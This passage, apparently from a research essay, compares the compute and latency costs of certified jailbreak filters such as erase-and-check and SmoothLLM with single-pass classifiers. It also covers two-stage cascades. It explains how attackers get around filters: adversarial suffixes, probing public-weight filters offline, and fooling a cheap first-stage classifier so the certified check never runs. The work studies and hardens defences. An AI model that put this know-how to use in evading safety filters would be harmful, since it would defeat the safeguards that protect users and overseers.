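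The added compute falls in proportion to the filter's size. With an 86-million-parameter filter, suffix erasure would add 0.7%, the smoothed filter 35% and insertion erasure 127%. But small filters are generally less accurate. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness to jailbreaks rose consistently with size. A filter that misses more plain requests also has a lower certified accuracy.

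The approximation behind these figures omits the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, so the long-prompt column is rougher than the other. The table also excludes instructions wrapped around each copy, verdicts written as text, and SmoothLLM's judge, all of which would add computation. Stopping early or deleting tokens instead of masking them would reduce it. With 90% of tokens deleted, the smoothed filter would add 3.3 times instead of 33. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Any filter would add proportionally more computation to such a model, because the undefended request would take less.

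### Waiting time

A classifier can take much longer to run than its arithmetic requires. The 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard needs about 88 billion operations to process 512 tokens. An Nvidia A100 would complete them in 0.3 milliseconds at its peak rate of about 312 trillion operations a second. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds, more than 300 times as long, probably because a small network reading one short text leaves most of the processor idle. The 22-million-parameter version took 19.3 milliseconds.

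An input classifier may add no noticeable delay. The service can start the classifier and the protected model together, and hold back the answer until the classifier has judged the prompt. If the classifier finishes before the protected model produces its first token, the user waits no longer than usual. The service wastes computation only on the few prompts it refuses.

The delay from certified checks with many passes is harder to hide this way. At the A100's peak rate, the 8-billion-parameter filter would need 0.01 seconds for one check of the short prompt, 0.2 seconds for suffix erasure, 10 seconds for 1,000 masked copies and 37 seconds for insertion erasure. Actual times would be longer. A service could bring even the last figure below half a second by spreading the copies over 100 processors.

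SmoothLLM also delays the first words of an answer. An ordinary chat service shows them while the model is still writing the rest, but SmoothLLM can't show anything until it has judged all its copies and chosen an answer by vote.

### The case for an uncertified classifier

A classifier can learn to recognise attacks that fall outside any practical edit budget. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on paraphrases, translations and prompts built with known jailbreak techniques. Erasure and smoothing, by contrast, did little against the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected.

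A service can screen every prompt with a capable filter for 3% extra computation, which leaves room for a second filter that checks the answers. The second filter can catch a dangerous request that nothing in the prompt gave away. If somebody discovers a new attack, the developer can add examples of it to the training data.

The weakness of single-pass classifiers is that they have no worst-case bound. Attackers with full access have defeated many uncertified defences, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the non-random defences they attacked this way refused almost nothing. They add that such defences can still be useful, since real attackers usually know less. This argument is fair for a company that keeps its filter's weights secret and can close the accounts of people who probe it. It is much weaker for a filter with public weights, such as Prompt Guard, because an attacker can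 test prompts against a private copy as often as they like.

No amount of human testing can supply the missing bound. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers. Expert testers outside the programme later found several, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

### The case for a certificate

A certificate holds whatever search method the attacker uses, so the defender doesn't need to keep retesting the protected cases as attacks improve. This matters most when the filter's weights are public, and when people can generate attacks automatically and share them, as they do with adversarial suffixes.

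Erase-and-check doesn't force a defender to give up the ordinary classifier's strengths. It always checks the full prompt as well as the shortened versions, so the filter's own verdict, h(x), and the verdict of the whole procedure, EC(x), satisfy

EC(x) ≥ h(x) for every prompt x.

The procedure therefore flags everything that the same filter would flag on its own, including paraphrases and role-play far outside the edit budget. Smoothing can miss some of these prompts, because a filter can flag the full prompt but pass most of its damaged copies. Adding the certificate to the classifier requires extra passes and causes extra false alarms.

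For suffix attacks, a left-to-right filter can score every prefix in a single pass. This adds the same 3.3% overhead as a plain classifier of the same size, so false alarms are the only remaining drawback. A suffix certificate is therefore easy to justify if the filter can be trained to pass the unfinished beginnings of harmless prompts. Protection against a block inserted anywhere has a 118-fold overhead but covers only one block of 20 tokens, and an attacker can avoid the guarantee by writing a longer introduction.

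### Checking only suspicious prompts

A defence can save computation by having a lightweight classifier read every prompt and running the certified check only on those that look suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a lightweight first layer rejected most of the images without the object. Anthropic's systems show that the design can work well for uncertified filters. In the version with two exchange classifiers, the first needed about a third as much computation per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Total computation was therefore about 43% of what the second classifier would have needed to read everything.

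If the first stage sent 5.5% of prompts on to the next stage, as Anthropic's probe does, the average cost of insertion erasure would fall from 118 times that of an undefended request to about 6.5 times, and the average cost of the smoothed filter from 33 times to 1.8 times.

The saving comes at the expense of the guarantee. Let s(x) be the cheap classifier's score and t its threshold. The two-stage defence flags a prompt only if

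s(x) ≥ t and EC(x) = 1.

The certificate ensures that EC(x′) = 1 for any edited prompt x′ within the budget, but s(x′) may fall below t, in which case the prompt goes straight to the protected model without the certified check. An attacker therefore only has to fool the single-pass classifier, which is the weaker of the two. The combined defence has no certificate on any prompt, even though it uses as much compute as a certified defence on suspicious ones.

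Kumar and colleagues optimised 20-token suffixes against DistilBERT. If a single DistilBERT pass had decided which prompts to check, erase-and-check would not have received any of the attacked prompts.

Combining two separately certified stages can also fail, depending on how the defence selects which stage's verdict to return. Mangal and colleagues studied this for image classifiers in 2022, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites their work as a counterpoint to the benefits of such designs. Their cascade returns the first verdict that a stage can certify. If the first stage certifies its verdict on the original image, the cascade reports that verdict as certified. On a slightly altered image, the first stage may give the same verdict but be unable to certify it. The cascade then moves on to the next stage, which may give a different verdict.

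In a two-stage prompt filter, the first stage's certificate has to cover its decision to send a prompt to the second stage. If the first stage provably finds a prompt x suspicious after any d₁ edits, and the second provably flags it after any d₂ edits of the same kind, the complete defence is certified for the smaller of d₁ and d₂. False alarms do less harm in the first stage because the second can clear them. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold for suspicion, which makes it easier to certify.

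Reversing the roles also preserves the guarantee. The single-pass classifier can refuse the prompts it finds clearly harmful and send all the others to the certified check, so one of the two will refuse an attacked prompt. But nearly all traffic is harmless and would still need the full check, so this saves almost no computation.

A service could instead run the certified check on a random sample of prompts. If it samples 5% of them, an attack within the budget has a 5% chance of being checked. That is poor protection against a single attack, but if somebody sends 100 of them, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is checked. This might be useful to a service that closes accounts after a confirmed attack, although it would already have answered some earlier prompts.

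The better solution is to put the two stages inside erase-and-check. For every shortened text, the smaller classifier runs first, and the larger filter runs only if the smaller one flags the text. The two act as a single filter that flags a text only if both parts do. The theorem holds for any filter, so it holds for this combination.

The cheap classifier doesn't need to resist attacks in this arrangement, because both parts only have to recognise the plain request. The certified accuracy is therefore the share of plain harmful requests that both flag. If the cheap classifier misses 5% of plain harmful requests, the certified accuracy can't exceed 95%.

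Suppose the small classifier has 86 million parameters and wrongly flags 1% of the shortened texts from harmless prompts. For insertion erasure, running it on all 3,811 texts adds 127% to the compute of the undefended request, and running the 8-billion-parameter filter on the flagged 1% adds about 118%. Together they add about 2.4 times the compute of the undefended request, instead of 118 times. For suffix erasure with separate passes, the added compute falls from 65% to about 1.4%.

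The same arrangement works for a smoothed filter, because its proof also applies to any filter. The 1,000 masked copies would then add about 68% instead of 33 times. But the certified radius may shrink, because a masked copy counts towards the clean score only if both parts flag it.

An attacker could still try to waste computation by sending prompts that the smaller classifier flags in every shortened form but the larger filter passes. A service can limit how many times the larger filter runs and refuse any prompt that reaches the limit. This would cause some extra false alarms but would not weaken the one-sided certificate.
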